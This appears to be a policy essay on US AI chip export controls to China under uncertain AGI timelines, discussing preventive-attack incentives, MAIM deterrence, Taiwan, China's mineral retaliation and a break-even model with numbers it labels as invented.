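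Applied to chips, the reasoning in Beijing would go like this:

1. American developers are ahead and will probably reach AGI first.
2. Their lead will soon become permanent.
3. Without enough chips, China can't catch up in time.
4. China can still damage the American projects today, but it won't be able to once AGI is defending them.
5. Attacking now is therefore better than waiting, even at a high price.

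A government that reasons this way will attack if q × r × L is greater than C. Here q is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead if nobody interferes, r is the share of that chance an attack would remove, L is the loss from living under the rival's dominance, and C is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. If q is 10 per cent and an attack would halve it, attacking makes sense only if L is more than 20 times C. If q is 60 per cent and an attack would still halve it, L need only be more than about 3.3 times C. Supporters of denial use the same kind of calculation to justify acting on a small chance of AGI.

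Chip denial could raise q, because it makes China less likely to keep up. It could also lower C, because a country that can't buy American chips has less trade to lose. But it might lower r, because a China with weaker AI would be worse at breaking into American networks.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what makes such an attack more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone who warns governments about AGI may therefore help to create the belief that makes an attack tempting.

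### Whether the conditions hold

There is little sign that Beijing expects a decisive American lead within a year or two. It has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to protect Huawei's sales, which it would probably not do if it expected such a lead. But it might change its mind quickly, as many Western forecasters did in November.

To act on the danger, China also has to see it coming. It can count American data centres from space, but it can't see how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, and even METR's readers got a redacted version of that information. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an analysis of the geopolitical risks of an AGI race, finds that such uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

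China could sabotage American AI development by bribing an employee, corrupting a training run or hacking a data centre's power supply. It could also destroy the data centre with missiles, but firing them at the United States would start a war between nuclear powers. Theft would be safer than any of these, and a government that can steal the leader's model has less reason to destroy it. Chip denial weakens this restraint, because a stolen model is less useful to a country without the chips to run many copies.

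A deliberate military attack therefore looks unlikely at present, while espionage and limited cyber sabotage look much more likely. Limited sabotage could still escalate if the victim mistook it for the start of a larger attack.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

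Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of its superintelligence and endanger everyone if it loses control. The rivals' responses could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on what the steps of escalation are, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

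"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also supports chip controls. It calls for governments to track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, mainly to stop smuggling and keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is a different purpose from keeping China permanently behind. Using denial to gain dominance is close to the kind of bid that MAIM is supposed to deter. If MAIM works, it also weakens the second premise of the argument for denial, because China could sabotage an American lead before it became decisive.

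Most critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear threats did. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that it depends on each country observing the other's progress, which is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A government could miss a breakthrough and fail to act in time, or wrongly believe one has happened and attack needlessly.

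*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, identifies another assumption behind deterrence by sabotage, which is that a government can detect a dangerous level of progress and that interrupting it will prevent smarter-than-human AI. Destroying hardware might only postpone such AI. At the rates of progress assumed earlier, a developer that lost half its compute would be set back by a little over three months. A saboteur would therefore have to strike repeatedly, whereas a nuclear power only has to be able to retaliate once.

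In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics such as Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). They say that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project endangered their survival, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. They are probably right that countries would be inclined to make such threats. But that makes MAIM more useful as a description of the danger than as a plan for avoiding it, at least until governments can tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance.

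Other proposals would make waiting less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the formula above, resilience lowers L. If China did the same, it would have less reason to attack, and Washington would have less reason to deny it chips.

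### Taiwan's chips as a restraint and as a target

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China could stop the supply by blockading or invading Taiwan, without attacking American soil.

Critics of denial argue that China has more reason to leave Taiwan alone if it needs the island's chips. When Washington stops TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese customers, China would lose less by disrupting the factories, while the United States would still lose a great deal. More generally, the threat of sanctions that cut off American technology can deter aggression only if China still has access to that technology.

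A blockade would deny chips to the United States, and it would take just as long to work as denying them to China. A year without new chips would cut American compute by as much as a complete ban would cut China's, and set American developers back by about four months. China wouldn't overtake them quickly, because Huawei's output is still small. If AGI were six months away, a blockade would come too late to matter much. It would be most useful to China if AGI were two or three years away, which is also when denial is most useful to the United States.

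Chips probably play only a small part in China's decisions about Taiwan. The Chinese government's claim to the island is political and much older than the AI industry. China held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The controls also leave much of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips in place. Chinese companies still buy ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and machinery, and the Nvidia chips they smuggle or rent are mostly made there too. An invasion would put this supply at risk, along with much of China's foreign trade.

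The restraint may be weakening whatever Washington does, because Beijing wants to replace foreign chips even when it can buy them. Washington can reduce the danger by making more chips at home, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but that takes years and would reduce America's own stake in defending Taiwan.

The evidence for either effect is very thin. It consists almost entirely of arguments about incentives, and nothing China has done around Taiwan since 2022 clearly resulted from the chip controls. A war over Taiwan would be so destructive that it would be reasonable to count even a slightly higher risk of one against denial, but not to put a precise figure on how much it should count.

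### How China has retaliated since 2022

China has already retaliated economically. In May 2023, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron. That July it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond.

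Rare earths gave China much more influence. These 17 metals are essential to the strong magnets in missiles, electric cars and some data-centre hardware. China controls roughly 60 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining, more than 90 per cent of refining and close to 90 per cent of finished magnets, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. Beijing sharply cut exports in 2025 in response to President Trump's tariffs, not chip controls, but the resulting truce covered technology as well as trade. In July of that year, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the magnet deal had included letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip again.

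The next confrontation did begin with an export control, when Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted firms to their majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025. Beijing announced much broader limits on rare earths in October. After Trump met Xi in Busan at the end of that month, both governments suspended their new rules for a year, and China suspended its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China kept a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

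*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the truce as resting on an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting the minerals. So China's retaliation led Washington to reverse one control and suspend another, and it discouraged new ones for about a year.

In November 2026, Washington issued a rule restricting remote access to rented advanced chips, days before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The summit still went ahead and was warm, with a brief hug, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On 24 November, China extended the suspension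 of its mineral export ban, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) think the two-month extension roughly matches the current trade truce. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) had described the truce's September extension as short. The timing helps Beijing in any case, because it will know by late January whether Congress has passed the chip bills, and data centre operators will still have three weeks left to get licences for their Chinese customers. China only has to let the suspension lapse to restore the ban.

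China also retaliates against American measures other than chip controls. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement, Seth reported in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (2026). In August it tightened controls on drone exports and punished six more American entities. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists the American restrictions Beijing was objecting to. They included restrictions on telecoms operators, routers, submarine cables and robots, but none on AI chips.

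### Whether the risks grow as AGI gets closer

The damage from a Chinese mineral ban depends much more on how soon other countries can supply the minerals than on anyone's view of AGI. Most new projects won't reach a useful scale before about 2035, so someone who expects AGI sooner has to assume that China can retaliate until it arrives. Earlier AGI would mean fewer years of losses, but Beijing may also use its strongest measures sooner if it thinks AGI is close.

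The risk of sabotage or war depends more on what leaders believe than on when AGI arrives. The risk is greatest when both governments expect one side to gain a decisive lead soon and the government that is behind thinks it still has time to prevent this. Expecting AGI soon therefore makes denial riskier as well as potentially more beneficial, but only if Beijing also expects AGI soon. A Chinese government that sees AI as an ordinary industry will respond to chip controls with trade restrictions and subsidies, much as it has so far.

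Selling chips openly would remove one grievance and give China more to lose from a conflict. China would still have a reason for a preventive attack, because American companies would have about four times as much compute as Chinese ones just by spending more. Disputes over tariffs, routers and Taiwan would also continue. If open sales helped Chinese developers catch up just as AI research sped up, American officials could become worried enough to consider sabotage themselves.

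Washington can lower the risk without giving up the controls. Chinese leaders will judge the danger partly by what Americans say the controls are for. Anthropic writes in its 2028 paper of locking in a lead, and Amodei writes of widening it over the next three to five years. Such language may help pass a bill in Congress, but it also suggests to Beijing that waiting will leave China worse off. China would have less reason to act first if Washington adopted a narrower aim, such as keeping AI chips from the Chinese military while American developers accept limits of their own, and acted accordingly.

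## How to choose when the date of AGI is uncertain

Washington has to choose a chip policy without knowing how Beijing will respond or when AGI will arrive. It can't wait to find out, because chips will either reach China or not in the meantime. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman advised the government to test its policies against several possible futures rather than rely on a single forecast. Their framework helps show which beliefs matter for export controls, but not how to weigh a gain in one future against a loss in another, which takes some arithmetic.

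### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The framework combines the answers to three questions, each with two possible answers, into eight possible worlds. First, AI progress may lead to superintelligence, or to a "bounded and jagged" AI that is superb at some tasks, poor at others and stops improving for a long time. Second, breakthroughs may be easy or hard for rivals to copy. Third, China may be racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using AI and imitating American advances.

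| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | What it means for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them across the whole chip supply chain, as far as officials can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Not discussed; protect model weights, compute and talent |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has its own substitute for US chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
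| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Not discussed; use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Valuable for slowing China, if they don't hinder sales elsewhere |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Not discussed; keep critical parts of AI at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Not discussed; make American systems the world's default |

The first question is whether superintelligence arrives, not when, so a timeline only partly answers it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 could both be describing World 1, although a chip sold in 2027 matters a great deal if the date is 2028 and hardly at all if it is 2045. A person can also expect AGI in 2028 followed by a long plateau, which combines a short timeline with Worlds 5 to 8.

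The value of chip controls depends more on how easy copying is than on whether there is superintelligence. Controls are still valuable if World 1 loses superintelligence and becomes World 5, but they may be useless if copying becomes easy, as in World 3.

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. But they also expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World 2, where China isn't racing, China would probably start overnight. It would still have the chips it had already bought, and a new ban would take a year or more to weaken its models. The fact that China isn't racing is therefore a weaker reason to sell it chips than it seems.

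Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, check each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Officials should also look for policies that work in several worlds, and know which policies they could reverse and which would do damage if the guess was wrong. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle cases where two worlds call for opposite policies. If strict controls are vital in World 1 and harmful in World 7, an official who thinks World 7 more likely might still be right to impose them, depending on how much more likely it is and how much is at stake in each world.

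### A break-even model

A simple model can show how likely a near AGI has to be before denial is worthwhile. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. It has five terms:

- p is the chance that decisive capability arrives while denial still works.
- S is the stakes, meaning the difference in value between a good and a bad outcome when it arrives.
- e is how much denial raises the chance of the good outcome.
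- C is the long-run cost of denial if AGI comes later, such as lost sales and stronger Chinese chipmakers.
- K is the cost of denial to peace and cooperation, whenever AGI arrives.

Denial is worthwhile if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

p × e × S > (1 − p) × C + K

Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

p* = (C + K) ÷ (e × S + C)

If S is 100, e is 0.10, C is 4 and K is 1, the threshold is 5 ÷ 14, or 36 per cent. The table shows how the threshold changes when one of the other numbers does.

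| Case | e | C | K | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.10 | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| Denial works half as well | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 56% |
| Denial works a fifth as well | 0.02 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| Smaller long-run cost | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| Larger long-run cost | 0.10 | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| Larger cost to peace | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 57% |
| Cost to peace equals e × S | 0.10 | 4 | 10 | 100% |

In the last row, K is at least as large as e × S, so denial isn't worthwhile even when AGI is certain to arrive in the window.

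Most of the disagreements about decisive leads, chips and enforcement are about the size of e. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a lead would be decisive and a 25 per cent chance that denial would determine who has it, e is 0.10. If those chances are 20 and 10 per cent, e is 0.02. If American developers would probably lose control of an AGI they rushed to build, e could be zero or negative.

The date of AGI matters less than either side tends to assume. People with different timelines should disagree about denial only when the threshold falls between their estimates of p, the chance that a control is in force when AGI arrives. In the earlier example with invented forecasts, if China replaced the missing chips by the end of 2030, p for a quick control was 40 per cent on the short forecast and 25 per cent on the long one. A threshold of 36 per cent falls between the two, so the forecasts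 lead to opposite policies. If China needed until 2035, p was 55 per cent on both forecasts, and both favour denial. If denial works only a fifth as well, neither forecast favours it.

The threshold also depends on the ratios of costs to benefits, not on the size of the policy. If ending the H200 licences brought a tenth of the benefit of a total ban at a tenth of each cost, the threshold would be the same. Uncertainty about AGI is therefore not in itself a reason for half measures. A half measure is better only if it reduces the costs by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit.

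### What the model leaves out

The model counts every arrival of AGI outside the window as late. But AGI could also arrive before denial takes effect, when lost sales have had little time to do harm. The chance of this is 35 per cent on the short forecast, and leaving C out of those cases lowers the threshold from 36 to 26 per cent. On the long forecast the chance is 10 per cent, and the threshold falls only to 33 per cent.

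The model also leaves out benefits of denial that don't depend on AGI, such as limiting surveillance in Xinjiang or the Chinese army's computing power. Anyone who values these benefits can subtract their value from K. If they are worth more than C and K together, denial is worthwhile on any timeline.

K may also rise with p. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a February 2025 Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson argues that China has put off moving against Taiwan partly because its relative strength grows every year. If the United States is about to develop AI that matters in war while China is cut off from chips, China has reason to move sooner. If K is 1 + 5p instead of 1, the threshold rises from 36 to 56 per cent, and at 1 + 9p no timeline is short enough to favour denial. K depends on Beijing's estimate of p, not Washington's, but both governments can read most of the same evidence.

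### Huge stakes and shared mistakes

S can outweigh everything else in the model. Someone who thinks that losing the race would be a permanent disaster might set S at 10,000 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 per cent. Almost any forecast would then justify denial, even if many chips got past the controls.

Anyone who puts very high stakes on losing the race should put similar stakes on a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI, which would be about as bad and which denial might make more likely. Let k be the amount by which denial raises the chance of such a disaster, so that K = k × S. When S is very large, C hardly matters and S cancels out, so denial is worthwhile only if p is greater than k ÷ e. If e is 0.10 and k is 0.02, p must be above 20 per cent, however high the stakes are. The argument is then about which of two small probabilities is larger, which a forecast of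 AGI cannot settle.

Errors in the estimates also tend to go together. A person who overestimates how fast AI is improving will probably set p too high and e too high as well, because fast progress is what would make a lead decisive. Suppose an official gives equal weight to two views, with the costs in the starting case:

| | p | e | Expected benefit of denial | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
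| Fast view | 60% | 0.15 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Slow view | 20% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Average of the two results | | | 4.6 | 3.4 |

By this calculation, denial is worthwhile. If the official had averaged the inputs first, to a p of 40 per cent and an e of 0.08, the benefit would have been only 3.2 and denial would have seemed slightly harmful. Averaging first is wrong because nearly all the benefit comes from the fast view.

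For the same reason, the correct answer can easily change. If the official's confidence in the fast view falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the benefit drops to 2.8 and the cost rises to 3.7. Much of the evidence for the fast view, including METR's estimate, rests on Anthropic's data, so a single flaw in those data would lower both p and e.

### Which mistakes Washington could undo

When a choice may be wrong, it matters how hard it is to reverse. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) points out that the US cannot take back chips once they are sold to China. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it had imported before Washington tightened its export rules in 2023, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

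The models trained on those chips can last even longer, because nobody can recall the copies once a model is published. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the welfare effects of withholding downloadable AI, notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

Lost customers may not come back either. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that Chinese firms have learned from repeated rounds of controls that Washington can cut them off abruptly, so it is risky to build long-term systems on American chips.

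The same distrust could mean that denying China more chips would lose little. Both Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* doubt that looser controls weaken China's push for self-sufficiency. If they are right, C should include only the small additional loss from further denial.

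Whether customers return after a year of denial can determine whether it is better to deny first or sell first. Suppose p is 30 per cent, just below the threshold, and officials will know in a year whether AGI will arrive in the window. A year of denial costs a tenth of C and K if it proves unnecessary and customers return. If they don't return, it costs all of C. A year of sales halves the benefit of denying chips later, because China keeps the ones it bought. The table gives the expected value of each choice compared with selling permanently.

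| Choice | If customers return | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sell for good | 0 | 0 |
| Deny for good | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Deny for a year, then decide | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Sell for a year, then decide | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If customers return, both flexible policies beat selling permanently, and denying first beats selling first. Selling first is the better of the two if customers don't return. The example overstates the value of flexibility, because it assumes officials will know the date of AGI by next December, which is very unlikely.

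Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing kept most of them out. So customers would probably return if their government let them, and another year of US denial would do little to change Beijing's position. However, developers that have rewritten their models for Huawei's chips have less reason to switch back.

Changing policy also has disadvantages. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the Biden and Trump administrations' inconsistent positions have left firms in the chip supply chain deeply unsure how to plan. A reversible policy loses much of its value if Washington changes course every few months.

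### Policies between denial and open sales

Officials could choose among several policies that fall between a ban and an open market. The table compares them with strict denial of both chips and tools.

| Policy | If AGI arrives before 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2035 | How Washington could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips through US clouds | Helps China until Washington cuts it off | Brings revenue and some dependence | Within weeks |
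| Sell older chips | Adds to China's compute | May slow Huawei, if Beijing admits them | Only for future chips |
| Cap the volume of sales | Limits what those sales add | Brings less revenue | Only for future chips |
| Check chips' locations | Catches some diversion of new chips | Also helps inspectors verify an agreement | Easily |
| Sell chips but deny tools | Gives China the most extra compute | Probably leaves China's chip industry weakest | Only for future chips |

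RAND favours renting chips over selling them, partly because US firms earn money both from selling the chips to an American cloud company and from renting them out. Washington can also bargain at each contract renewal, whereas customers who buy chips replace them only every three or four years.

The main weakness of renting is that Washington can use the threat of cutting China off only once, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. Doing so early gives up future leverage for a small gain and encourages Beijing to rely on its own chips. But if Washington waits too long, the customer will already have trained its model.

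If Chinese developers rent AI chips from American cloud providers instead of buying them, Washington might learn how advanced the developers are, because US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from those providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent in third countries. So they may refuse supervised renting, or use it only for work they don't mind Washington seeing.

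The November rule moved US policy part of the way towards RAND's proposal, perhaps unintentionally, because it left data centres in the United States open to Chinese companies. Tan had predicted in May that closing off only foreign data centres would push these companies towards American ones. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department regulate access to both. Nanos and colleagues listed it among forthcoming legislation in early December.

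Selling older chips has more support in Washington. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* proposes letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, to reduce China's incentive to improve its own. But a chip that is old by Nvidia's standards can still be better than anything China makes. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. A speaker at a CFR media briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip available to China, presumably comparing it with the weakened chips that Nvidia could already sell there.

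Under a rule that keeps China 18 months behind Nvidia, each improvement in Nvidia's best chips also reaches China automatically 18 months later. AI Frontiers proposes instead to allow only chips that match what Chinese firms already make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, and Chinese developers would gain more chips but not better ones.

Quantity still matters, because many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones. AI Frontiers calculates that the H200 rule's cap could allow sales of as many as two million chips, with more computing power than China's smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei 910Cs combined. It favours a cap based on the ratio of American to Chinese total compute. It put that ratio in April at between 9 and 12 to 1, and suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales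 only while the ratio was at least 10 to 1.

Such a cap depends on an accurate estimate of China's compute. Suppose the United States has 100 units and China has ten, but officials count only eight because they have missed some smuggled chips. Under Moolenaar's rule they would approve two more units, giving China 12 and reducing the true ratio to 8.3 to 1. Actual estimates are at least this uncertain. The Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. AI Frontiers also criticises Moolenaar's proposal for counting only once a year, since one wrong estimate could distort a year of orders for chips that last much longer. A cautious target and smaller, more frequent approvals would help.

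Location checks would make the other policies work better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on officials being able to see who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls provide no way to do either. One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing.

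The checks don't show who is using the chip, so a data centre in Malaysia could pass while renting to a Chinese company. They also do nothing about chips that smugglers have already moved. But they could reduce K as well as raise e, because the same technology could help inspectors verify an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let China regain access to advanced chips if others could verify its assurances. Beijing would then have a reason to accept inspection, which it wouldn't have under a permanent ban.

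Thompson proposes the boldest of these policies, which is to sell China chips but deny it chipmaking tools. China could buy Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei could have TSMC make its designs. Thompson wants China to depend on Taiwan again so that it would lose more from a war. He accepts that selling the chips would remove the main restraint on Chinese AI, and that stricter equipment controls might lead China to develop rival tools.

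In the model, this plan lowers K but gives up nearly all of e. That is a good trade for someone who thinks a war over Taiwan is the greatest danger or who expects no decisive capability before the mid-2030s, but a very bad one for someone who expects a decisive lead by 2029. The forecasts of late 2026 make the plan harder to defend than when Thompson proposed it, though its equipment controls would be useful on all but the shortest timelines.

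For a government unsure when AGI will arrive, renting chips to China looks better than selling them, provided the government can cut off access in time. Location checks are worth having under almost any forecast, because they reduce smuggling without denying chips to legitimate buyers.

### Signs that should change the choice

All of these policies work better if officials decide in advance what would make them change course. International Center for Law & Economics recommends clear metrics and regular reassessment. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier moves, how quickly others copy new abilities and how China's investment shifts. In terms of the model, these are the most useful signs:

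| Sign | What it changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up at several companies, and the rate keeps rising | Raises p and e | Restrict chip sales and rentals |
| AI progress slows for a year or more despite growing compute | Lowers p | Loosen chip sales, but keep controls on tools |
| Chinese developers quickly match models that American companies never released | Lowers e | Put more effort into security against theft |
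| China makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, or gets its own EUV machines working | Shortens the window, so lowers p | Expect less from chip denial |
| Beijing admits American chips freely and Huawei loses orders | Raises C | Take the case for selling more seriously |
| Beijing pools its chips in one project and starts to treat AGI as urgent | Raises K, and e if chips are still the limit | Stop leaks and step up talks |
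| Both governments let inspectors into their data centres | Makes denial worth trading away | Relax controls in stages |

Brookings's February argument for selling H200 chips to China shows why it helps to name such signs. The argument rested partly on the claim that AI progress had stalled, so anyone who accepted it had a clear reason to reconsider when progress sped up.

Some of the signs will appear too late. In its paper on the compute gap, CSIS warned that Washington might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happened. China could, for example, hide a large cluster's electricity use inside an aluminium smelter's. If AGI is two years away, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese breakthrough before cutting off China's access to rented chips will probably act too late. It would do better to act on signs of acceleration in American companies because it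 can observe those sooner, especially if evaluators inside the companies send it unredacted reports.

Forecasts also move back and forth, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2025 and 2026. A government with a single threshold of 36 per cent might have loosened its controls and tightened them again within 18 months, causing the confusion that Chatham House describes. It could avoid this by using two thresholds, for instance tightening when p rises above 45 per cent and loosening only when p falls below 25 per cent. While p stayed between the two, the government would leave the rules alone, so chipmakers and their customers could plan ahead.
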